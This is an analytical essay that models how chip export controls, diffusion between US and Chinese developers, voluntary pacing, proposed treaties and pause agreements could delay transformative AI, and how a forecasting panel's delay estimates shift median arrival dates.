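Diffusion is the spread of methods and capabilities from the leading developer to those behind it. It includes published research, staff who change jobs, stolen secrets, general gains in efficiency, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an older report, the think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. That estimate counts cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms, so a country cut off from new chips gets only part of the benefit.

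Gan puts diffusion into an equation for the follower's progress:

dF_B/dt = r + δ × (F − F_B).

F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and r is the speed of the follower's own research. The last term is diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. In the full model, r rises as the follower gets more compute and better AI. Diffusion stops if the follower catches up.

In Gan's calibration, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that halted. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because a halted leader produces nothing new to copy, and diffusion slows as the gap closes, leaving the follower to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own slow research. To fit both figures, the diffusion rate δ has to be 10.6% a month, and diffusion has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

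The 81% is an estimate, not a measurement, and Gan took the lag and the catch-up time behind it from judgments by the AI Futures Project. The share is also sensitive to the lag. In a simpler version of the calculation, with constant research speeds and the same 12-month catch-up time, it is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

The simpler version is still useful for seeing what export controls do. Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed v. The gap grows until diffusion exactly makes up for the follower's slower research, and from then on

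lag = (1 − r/v) / δ

catch-up time after a halt = ln(v/r) / δ.

The table uses Gan's 10.6% and 81%, but Gan doesn't report these results. All figures are in months. The first row differs from the calibration's 6 and 12 months because research accelerates in the full model.

| Follower | Lag behind a moving leader | Time to catch a halted leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As in the calibration | 7.7 | 15.9 |
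| Own research at half speed | 8.5 | 22.4 |
| Diffusion at half speed | 15.3 | 31.7 |
| No research of its own | 9.4 | never |

Halving the follower's own research adds less than a month to its lag. If research output grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan, halving it requires cutting research compute to a quarter. The follower stays close as long as the leader keeps advancing and the follower can keep copying it. The lost research delays the follower by more than six months only if the leader halts. A small gap between models is therefore weak evidence that chip controls have failed.

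But the equation leaves out the chips that diffusion requires. A developer that distils an American model still needs chips to train its own model on the outputs, and testing a published method takes chips too. Kimi K3 needed rented Nvidia chips, regardless of what Moonshot had learned from others. Chip controls must therefore slow diffusion to some extent, so they probably delay China by more than the second row shows.

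Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. According to Parekh's summary, DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, now three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation were blocked completely. If relative research speeds stay the same, the lag in the formula above is inversely proportional to δ, so their estimate would mean that distillation accounts for between one third and two thirds of all diffusion. The estimate is informal and reached the public third-hand, but the researchers who made it are well placed to judge.

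The calibration probably makes the follower's own research too slow. At the same capability and date, it runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. With square-root returns, that implies the follower has about 1/58 of the leader's research compute, far less than the 1/9 or 1/3.5 in Parrack's figures. Gan also reports that a follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. A follower with a six-month lag would probably take between 4.4 and 12 months to catch up, unless Chinese researchers get much less out of each chip.

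### How controls could move the first arrival

Catch-up time limits how long American companies can stop on their own without losing the lead. In Gan's model, the follower's compute disadvantage raises that limit from 4.4 months to 12 months. A 12-month halt would delay the first arrival by somewhat less than 12 months, because chips would accumulate during the halt.

Slowing down is an alternative to halting. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is again close to the square root. An American lab could then match its Chinese rival's research speed with a little under a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack argues that American labs could therefore slow down without falling behind, and that the compute advantage matters more than the few months' lead in models. The argument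 depends on security, because if China can steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it could take most of the capability lead overnight.

All this makes a delay possible but does not cause one. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, expects every month of lead to help safety, because both sides would abandon caution in a tight race. Anthropic, which competes with the companies that the controls hold back, says in a post about two possible versions of 2028 that engagement with China on safety is most likely if America defends its compute advantage. These are claims about what a leader would do with a bigger lead. American companies also race each other, and a bigger national lead does not reduce that competition.

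The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from 2025, argues that controls make the race worse because they convinced Beijing that Washington sees AI as a contest with one winner, and because they blocked an international safety regime that can't work without China. If so, controls bring the first arrival sooner by ruling out a joint slowdown. Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across the economy and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence. That would weaken the case for racing, whatever the controls do. It is unknown whether the controls' effect on racing brings the first arrival sooner or later, and I would not trust a confident forecast either way.

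The same essay raises a less likely possibility with a much larger effect. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to artificial general intelligence using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't. A war there would cut off the supply of advanced chips to everyone. Like any unlikely long delay, this possibility hardly moves the median date of first arrival but adds to the late tail.

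The effect of redirected chips is clearer. Nvidia can't meet demand, so American buyers probably get at least some of the chips that China doesn't, which brings the first arrival sooner. I know of no measurement of how many, but a rough calculation limits the size of the effect. If controls had given American developers as much compute as all of China had in RAND's 2025 figures, American compute would have risen by 16%, or about six weeks of growth at 3.5-fold a year. Lost sales also have a small effect in the other direction because, as the Cairo Review points out, they reduce what chip companies can spend on research.

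The same chips would matter far more in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so three million of them would have the computing power of between two and three data centres the size of Colossus 2.

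### Do controls spur efficiency or bind more over time?

Critics of the controls say that scarcity has made Chinese developers better at using what they have. Parekh traces the pattern to DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to the American frontier in January 2025. Doubling training efficiency makes up for about six and a half months of compute growth, so such gains could matter a lot. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, and a company with more chips can use them too. An efficiency gain that everyone copies leaves the follower about as far behind as before and brings the first arrival slightly sooner. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the time of R1. If scarcity kept producing gains that rivals couldn't match, the gap should have gone on shrinking.

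The efficiency argument is stronger for chipmaking, where a country keeps the factories it builds. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (Khalid, 2026) cites an analysis that found Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had matured further than seemed plausible a few years ago. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead.

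Supporters reply that the shortage is getting worse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's, while Chinese demand for computing grows exponentially. CNAS argued earlier that each new generation of chips a country can't buy puts it further behind. Parrack adds that a compute advantage matters more once AI does much of the research.

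These claims mostly concern different periods. Nearly all the evidence suggests that controls will bind harder until about 2028, because Huawei is stuck with older processes, Chinese firms are losing access to rented chips, and distillation is getting more difficult. In the 2030s, Chinese-made chipmaking machines and memory could undo much of that. Since many forecasts now put the milestones before 2030, the supporters' claim matters more for the median date in China, and the critics' claim matters more for the late part of the range.

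To illustrate what each would do, suppose first arrival follows the invented forecast used earlier, which has a median of 36 months and a gap of 46 months between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

- **Controls bind more over time.** China's lag is three months now and grows by two months a year. China's median is month 45, and its range widens to 54 months, because the delay is longest in futures where AI comes late.
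- **China adapts.** The lag is nine months now and shrinks by one month a year. China's median is month 42, and its range narrows to 42 months.

The two claims affect the date of the first arrival only through what American companies, the current leaders, do. If controls bind more over time, these companies have more room to slow down in futures where AI comes late, and slowing down would move the median later and widen the range. If China adapts, they have less room to slow down, and the first arrival stays close to the no-slowdown forecast or comes a little sooner as they copy China's new methods.

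Washington may also change course. In December, Rhodium Group wrote in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the US could trade controls away in deals with China or enforce them strictly, but thought something in between more likely. This adds little uncertainty to China's date. If strict enforcement has an even chance of happening and would delay China by six months, the median of the invented forecast moves three months later and its standard deviation rises only from 18 months to 18.2.

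## What agreements and cooperation do to the date

Export controls affect when transformative AI first arrives only through how the leading companies use their lead. An agreement can bind those companies directly. To delay transformative AI, it has to limit something that AI development needs, such as chips, training runs, research or the use of the newest models in research. The declarations that governments and companies signed in late 2026 limit none of these.

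### Declarations that set no limits

On 9 November 2026, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) lists all the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promise shutdown mechanisms, outside testing where appropriate, and alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks teeth.

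A company could keep all of these promises and still train the same models on the same chips on the same schedule. Outside testing might delay a release by a few weeks, but the forecasters' milestones depend on what a company has built, whether or not the public can use it. The Call therefore has no direct effect on the median or the spread.

The Call could affect the date indirectly, though probably not by much. Shared incident reports might persuade governments that they need a real limit, and a working shutdown mechanism would let companies begin any later pause more quickly. If the Call raised the chance of a 12-month delay by two percentage points, the median forecast would move later by about a week.

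Talks between the United States and China are at a similar stage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). A hotline doesn't limit chips or training, but it would be more useful once the two countries had a limit to enforce, because a government that suspected cheating could ask about it before responding.

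### Cooperation that speeds progress or makes it easier to predict

Some forms of cooperation would bring transformative AI sooner. Under Gan's takeoff equations, two equally large companies that pooled all their chips would do research 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two) and finish takeoff in 14.4 months instead of 18.

A joint American and Chinese project would gain much less. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so adding China's chips would speed up research by only about 5% and shorten takeoff by less than three weeks. Gan doesn't report these figures, and they exclude what the partners would gain by sharing ideas and avoiding duplicate experiments.

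Shared research helps followers most, because the leader already knows most of what is shared. The other developers then reach transformative AI sooner after the first one does, which leaves the leading company or country less time to slow down without being overtaken. Sharing also weakens any fixed limit on training compute, because every developer can do more with the compute it is allowed.

Cooperation can also make the date easier to predict. A published development schedule would do this if everyone trusted it to hold. Publishing information can help even when nobody agrees to slow down. METR's October assessment of Anthropic considerably shortened the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and regular reports from every leading company would leave forecasters with less to guess, without changing the arrival date itself.

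### Amodei's legal speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI progress. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time making AI safe.

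The November essay turns this into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that develops a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend this wait substantially. The speed limit is a shorter version of the nine-month age limit that the AI Futures Project proposed in August.

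*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the waiting period, if it started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions. That start date is optimistic, because American AI legislation has largely stalled and the new Congress only takes office in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a law that takes a year to pass could come too late to delay it.

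Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Parekh reports that it is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

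Critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, will follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but that overstates the delay because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. This is probably why Lifland estimates a delay of only four weeks for TED-AI.

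A delay of 3.5 to 5 months is also well short of the year or two Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from a longer waiting period or from the fifth principle. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers to have an agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security, instead of capping the compute companies use for capabilities research. Each delay would last until safety research caught up, so the arrival date would depend partly on progress in safety, which is hard to forecast.

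OpenAI proposed something similar on the same day. Its leaders called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only as they prove their safeguards work. As Parekh notes, they named no enforcer and no waiting period. Until companies agree on a limit, this proposal has no more direct effect on the date than the Paris Call.

### The dispute over a pause

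Amodei wants to slow AI development but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks America has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

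Lifland replies that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious. The two countries could then negotiate a longer slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

The main disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks a year or two would help a great deal. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably requires an agreement with China. In Gan's calibration, a halted leader stays ahead for about 12 months, so a one-year delay, the low end of Amodei's range, might fit within the American lead.

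Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow too. This argument weakens Amodei's worry about authoritarian states if a pause is short, but much less if it is long, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up through their own research.

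Companies face the same constraint. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that if the leading companies can't get a global pause, they can pause together for only about as long as their joint lead over the next company. Two companies with a joint lead of two months could pause for about two months, or slightly more, since the next company would need longer than the initial lag to catch up.

### Plan A and MIRI's agreement

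Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a much longer delay. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI, so that neither has to worry about the other racing ahead. The project presents it in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario published in July 2026 in which the two governments' actions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

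The scenario proceeds in four steps:

1. In 2029, the United States and China agree not to race. Each declares its computing infrastructure, and new training runs stop worldwide while the countries negotiate.
2. Development resumes slowly. Developers publish all their AI research, which allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.
3. In 2035, AI reaches the level of top human experts and the countries pause frontier development.
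4. In 2040, they restart it and superintelligence arrives.

Inspectors need to count chips, check which data centres hold them, and confirm that training takes place only in audited clusters. Publishing the research lets each side see what the other is working on. The plan also includes what the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence that would put both sides' chips at risk.

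The delay comes partly from slower development before 2035 and partly from the five-year pause. Without a deal, the remaining work would have taken about a year. One member of the group told Axios that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade.

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but says it doesn't expect governments to carry it out. The group does try to predict what would happen if they did, so the 2040 date is a forecast for a world in which Plan A is adopted and lasts. It is not the group's median, and the group's November forecasts point to much earlier dates.

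Those newer forecasts also create a problem for the scenario's timetable. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, a deal signed in 2029 would probably come too late to delay superintelligence by ten years, so the same plan would have to start much sooner.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement, with no fixed end date, to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example treaty. MIRI accepts that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would be costly for industry and financial markets.

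The AI Futures Project calls a complete and permanent pause Plan S. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* gives two objections to it: it would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades, and a longer pause gives secret projects more time to succeed. MIRI's agreement isn't meant to be permanent, but it faces the same risks if safe development takes a long time.

| Proposal | What it limits | When it ends | Intended delay |
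| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's speed limit | Use of the newest models in AI research | No end date, but each wait lasts 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for TED-AI |
| Plan A | Training and frontier development | 2040 | 10 years for superintelligence |
| MIRI's agreement | Development of superintelligence | When developers can build it safely | Unknown |

### Why a pause becomes harder to maintain

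Countries will keep to a pause only if cheating doesn't pay. Gan models this as a game between a leader and a follower who have agreed to pause for 36 months. Each can comply or secretly continue development, and the follower starts six months behind. Gan assigns each country a value for every outcome:

- If both comply, each gets 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 1.0.
- If one cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

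Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own development, which leaves both with a payoff of 1.0.

Let m be the average rate at which monitoring would detect a secret programme, in findings per month, and let w be the number of months available to respond. The chance that cheating goes undetected for that long is e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

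1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5,

which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. If there is less time to respond, monitoring has to detect cheating faster.

Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings per month. Before that reduction, complying is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will agree to monitoring that produces more than 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, they need at least 6.89 months to respond.

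The time available is the follower's catch-up time, which is 12 months at the start. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later makes faster progress. Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, even though neither country's AI has improved. Once it drops below 6.89 months, in month 18.9, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by cooperating.

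| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| A country needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

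With monitoring at half the cost, the game stops applying at month 31.8, but cooperation does not fail then, because only 4.2 months of the pause remain and a secret programme would need longer than that to catch up. By the same reasoning, Gan's figures imply that a shorter pause, of just under 26 months, could hold to the end with monitoring at the original cost. Monitoring would deter cheating until month 18.9, and the approaching restart would deter it afterwards.

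Plan A calls for a five-year pause, but it also allows a large build-up of chips and lets other developers catch up with the leader, and both shorten the time available to respond. To last that long, the pause would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a stronger deterrent than in Gan's example. Open research and the threat to destroy chips might provide some of this. If the countries also stopped adding chips, catch-up time would no longer shrink.

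The exact months depend on many assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, keeps them constant throughout the pause, and assumes that every finding is true and public. Gan also fixes the leader's own opportunity to cheat at 12 months. If growing compute shortens that too, the last supportable month could fall to 12.4. Being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss in the game, even though in the same calibration a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach TED-AI first.

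Even when cooperation can be sustained, the countries might not cooperate, because racing is also a stable outcome. At the minimum level of monitoring, cheating still has a 68% chance of success. That much monitoring deters a country that weighs the gamble as Gan does, but not one that values winning more.

The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. Gan's main example uses lower catastrophe risks than the underlying takeoff model. With that model's higher risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that a country would keep waiting even if another country cheated, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

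### How the risk of collapse changes a ten-year delay

An agreement that stops all AI progress delays superintelligence by as long as the agreement lasts, provided development then resumes at its old speed. For example, if superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, a ten-year halt would move its arrival to 2040, or to an earlier date if the agreement collapsed first.

The table shows the delays, in years, if the agreement has the same chance of collapsing every year. The annual risks are illustrative.

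| Annual risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | 10th percentile | Median delay | Mean delay | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 82% | 5.2 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 2.1 | 10 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 10% | 35% | 1.0 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 11% | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 10 |

If the agreement has a 10% risk of collapsing each year, the planned date of 2040 becomes a range from 2031 to 2040, with a median in the second half of 2036. At 5%, the median delay is still the full ten years, even though there is a 40% chance that the agreement collapses before then. These figures assume that the countries sign the agreement.

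The real delays would probably be shorter. Chips that accumulate during the agreement would speed up development if the agreement collapsed, and under Plan A, AI would have made some progress before 2035. A secret project could reach superintelligence while the agreement was still officially in force.

The risk may also change over time. Gan's game suggests that it would rise as compute accumulates. Alexander hopes that countries could instead use the time during a pause to make the pause more secure, which would lower the risk. The median delay differs between these cases even if the pause has a 35% chance of lasting ten years in both. If the risk rises steadily from zero, the median is 8.1 years. If it starts high and falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the time elapsed, the median is 4.3 years.

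When an agreement is likely to collapse, planning for it to last longer adds little delay. With a constant 10% risk of collapse each year, extending the plan from 10 years to 20 raises the mean delay from 6.2 years to 8.3 but leaves the median at 6.6. An agreement with no end date, such as MIRI's, would have the same median and a mean of 9.5 years if it ended only by collapsing. Reducing the annual risk to 5% would raise its median delay to 13.5 years.

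## How likely a slowdown is, and what that adds to the median

An overall forecast also needs the probability that governments or companies slow AI down at all, because a treaty that nobody signs causes no delay. The most direct public estimate comes from a Swift Centre panel of expert forecasters. Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, commissioned the panel to forecast how long deliberate pacing will delay TED-AI, and Oscar published the results on 8 December 2026.

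### What the panel forecast

The forecasters estimated the chance that pacing will delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They gave one set of estimates for pacing that the US government mandates and another for deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary slowdowns by companies. Each estimate combines judgments about whether anyone adopts a restriction, how long it lasts, and how much it slows AI progress.

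The pooled forecast gives a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind causes a delay of a year or more. Oscar interpolated between the four thresholds and got a mean delay of about 8 months and a median of about 4 months.

The mean is twice the median because of the long delays. If delays are spread evenly between zero and four months, and evenly between four and twelve, then delays of under a year contribute about 3.5 months to the mean. The other 4.5 months come from the 19% chance of a longer delay, so those would have to average about two years.

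Oscar treats the panel as one important input, because generalist expert forecasters are usually good at near-term predictions, but he advises against deferring to it fully. Such forecasters have a weaker record on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress more than AI experts did, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The panel's question is largely political, which suits generalists. But a forecaster who expects TED-AI too late also assumes lawmakers have more time to act than they do, and so may overestimate the chance of a long delay.

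### Where the forecasters disagreed

They disagreed most about long delays. Their answers imply that, if pacing delays TED-AI by at least one year, the chance that the delay reaches two years ranges from 17% to 80%. Multiplying the pooled 19% by that range gives a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay.

Much of this variation comes from the forecasters' disagreement about how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and about how likely the two countries are to reach a deal. Only someone who expects China to catch up slowly can expect a long American slowdown without a deal. In Gan's calibration, a leader that pauses alone stays ahead for about 12 months. If the true limit is anywhere near that, the United States might manage a one-year delay by itself, but a two-year delay would probably require China's cooperation.

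What the U.S. and Chinese governments agree on today would not delay transformative AI. They agree most strongly that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Swiss security institute GCSP. Such testing does not limit how fast companies develop the next model.

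The forecasters also thought that a longer slowdown would require government intervention. One or two companies can slow down by themselves, but getting every company near the frontier to join them is much harder. Governments are more likely to act across the whole industry after AI has caused a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some idea of how soon such a catastrophe might happen. It covers AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be 4% to 5% a year, or about 5% between now and the start of 2028. The risk is probably not constant, and a smaller incident might be enough to alarm a government. Still, for a catastrophe of this size to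 trigger federal pacing before 2028, it would have to happen unusually early.

The forecasters think state governments are more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing, but less able to cause a major delay. Federal pacing would need the support of either the President or two thirds of both chambers of Congress, which is enough to override a veto.

Some forecasters thought that companies' existing voluntary measures may already guarantee a one-month delay. That is plausible, given Lifland's estimate that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would delay TED-AI by about four weeks if it lasted throughout takeoff. The federal government's measures probably add little. GCSP describes a presidential order from June that directs agencies to design a voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before its release. This would postpone the model's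 release but not its development.

### From the panel's delays to a new median

Oscar combined the panel's forecast with the AI Futures Project's no-slowdown forecasts as follows:

1. Take each author's distribution of TED-AI dates from the August 2026 runs of the AI Futures Model.
2. Adjust it to match the author's November median and November probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027. The November forecasts assume no more pacing than in the recent past.
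3. Draw a delay from the panel's pooled forecast for any deliberate pacing, and add it to the arrival date.
4. Find the median of the resulting dates.

The new medians are 7 to 9 months later than the old ones. These are Oscar's own estimates, and the AI Futures Project has not endorsed them.

A simplified version shows why the shift is so close to the mean delay. Suppose the no-slowdown forecast is a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates, with a median 14 months from now, around the start of 2028. Suppose also that the delay has a 30% chance of being one month, 30% of being four months, 21% of being eight, 10% of being 15, and 9% of being 36. These delay figures are invented, but they match the panel's 19% chance of a delay of a year or more, its median of four months and its mean of about eight. The table gives dates in months from now, to the nearest half month.

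| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10th to 90th | Chance of arrival by end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No slowdown | 4.5 | 14 | 44.5 | 40 | 75% |
| With the delays | 8.5 | 21.5 | 56.5 | 48 | 60% |

The delays reduce the chance of arrival by month 14 from 50% to 28%, and the chance of arrival doesn't reach 50% until month 21.5. The median date is therefore 7.5 months later, which is close to the mean delay of 7.9 months and almost twice the median delay.

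Some of these delays are long, but the median still moves by about the mean delay. A 36-month delay moves the median no further than a 24-month delay would, which makes the shift smaller than the mean delay, but the forecast's skew increases the shift by roughly the same amount.

The panel's disagreement about very long delays therefore has little effect on the median. If every delay of a year or more in this example lasted 15 months, the median would be month 21. If they all lasted 36 months, it would be month 22.5. The 90th percentile would move much more, from month 51 to month 60.5.

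Adding the delays also widens the forecast. The 10th percentile moves four months later and the 90th moves twelve, so the range between them grows by a fifth, from 40 months to 48. The early dates move less because the milestone can still arrive early only if the delay is short. A forecast with a much wider original range would widen by a smaller proportion.

Oscar's method is less reliable for the spread than for the median. The November forecasts put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so each forecaster's median can't be very far from the end of 2027. Matching both the median and the end-2027 probability therefore fixes nearly the same point on the curve twice and barely constrains its width. The width comes mostly from the August runs of a model that METR's findings soon contradicted. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even the most aggressive August forecast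 gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November.

The calculation may also count some pacing twice, because the November forecasts already include recent pacing. If some panellists counted companies' existing measures toward the first month of delay, adding the panel's delays to those forecasts would count those measures again. The error is probably a month at most, but that is not negligible in a shift of 7 to 9 months.

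The change in the probability of a later arrival may matter more for planning than the median. Oscar gives the example of someone who raises their probability of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 from about 20% to about 40% once they account for pacing. Work that is useful only if TED-AI arrives after 2028 would then be about twice as valuable. In the simplified version, the same probability rises from 25% to 40%.

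### Whether short timelines make pacing less likely

Oscar's calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely on every timeline. Oscar doubts this, and expects the extra time governments have on long timelines to matter more than the extra alarm on short ones.

The panel's answers on government-mandated pacing somewhat support that view. Four forecasters put the chance of at least a one-month delay at 25% to 30%, and four put it at 55% to 70%. The lower group tended to have the shortest AI timelines. With only eight people, this is weak evidence, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust Congress to act. A forecaster who expects TED-AI soon and doubts that governments will act also might not expect them to act if it came later.

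The split suggests that 7 to 9 months may be too much to add to the forecasts Oscar started from. The pooled forecast averages over people with short and long timelines, but the AI Futures Project's timelines are very short, so anyone who accepts them should probably give more weight to the panel's lower group, at least on government pacing. Voluntary pacing may be different because companies can slow down within weeks.

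If the length of a delay depended on when TED-AI would otherwise have come, the spread would change more than the median. In the simplified version, every delay could be half as long if TED-AI would have come before month 14 and one and a half times as long if it would have come later, which keeps the average delay the same. The median then moves by 6.6 months instead of 7.5, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile grows from 48 months to almost 59. If alarm matters more and the early futures get the longer delays, the median moves by 8 months. The range is then about 49 months, because a few of the early futures get a delay of four and a half years.

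If TED-AI is close, any slowdown would have to begin very soon. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks superintelligence has a median date of perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown, and looks for ways to get aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. The essay recommends three:

- persuading AI companies to slow down without government involvement
- a law or executive order in California
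- federal action, if a major incident occurs within six months.

The incident would have to be roughly ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jurkovic recommends where people should direct their efforts but doesn't estimate how likely any of these are to succeed. Still, the list fits the panel's view that states are more likely to attempt pacing, and that broad federal action may depend on a catastrophe.

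A short slowdown could also lead to a longer one. Oscar suspects that the forecasters underrate this, since a brief pause would give governments time to understand the situation and pass a law extending the pause. That would make two-year delays more likely, which would mostly affect the late end of the forecast. The forecasters' doubts about China apply here too, because each month of an American pause gives Chinese developers time to catch up.

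Pacing is probably also more likely in more dangerous futures, because major warning incidents tend to happen in them. Suppose someone estimates the overall risk by averaging the risk with pacing and the risk without it, weighted by probability. Oscar concludes that the estimate will be too pessimistic if they ignore this link, because the futures in which nobody slows down are on average safer than they appear.

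### What other forecasts include

Few other forecasts estimate how much a policy would move the date. Some cover only whether a government will adopt one. *Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) cites a question that the forecasting platform Metaculus opened in 2022: "Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?" The answer could be yes even if the restrictions slowed nobody down or came years after TED-AI, so the probability of a yes can't replace the Swift Centre's 19%.

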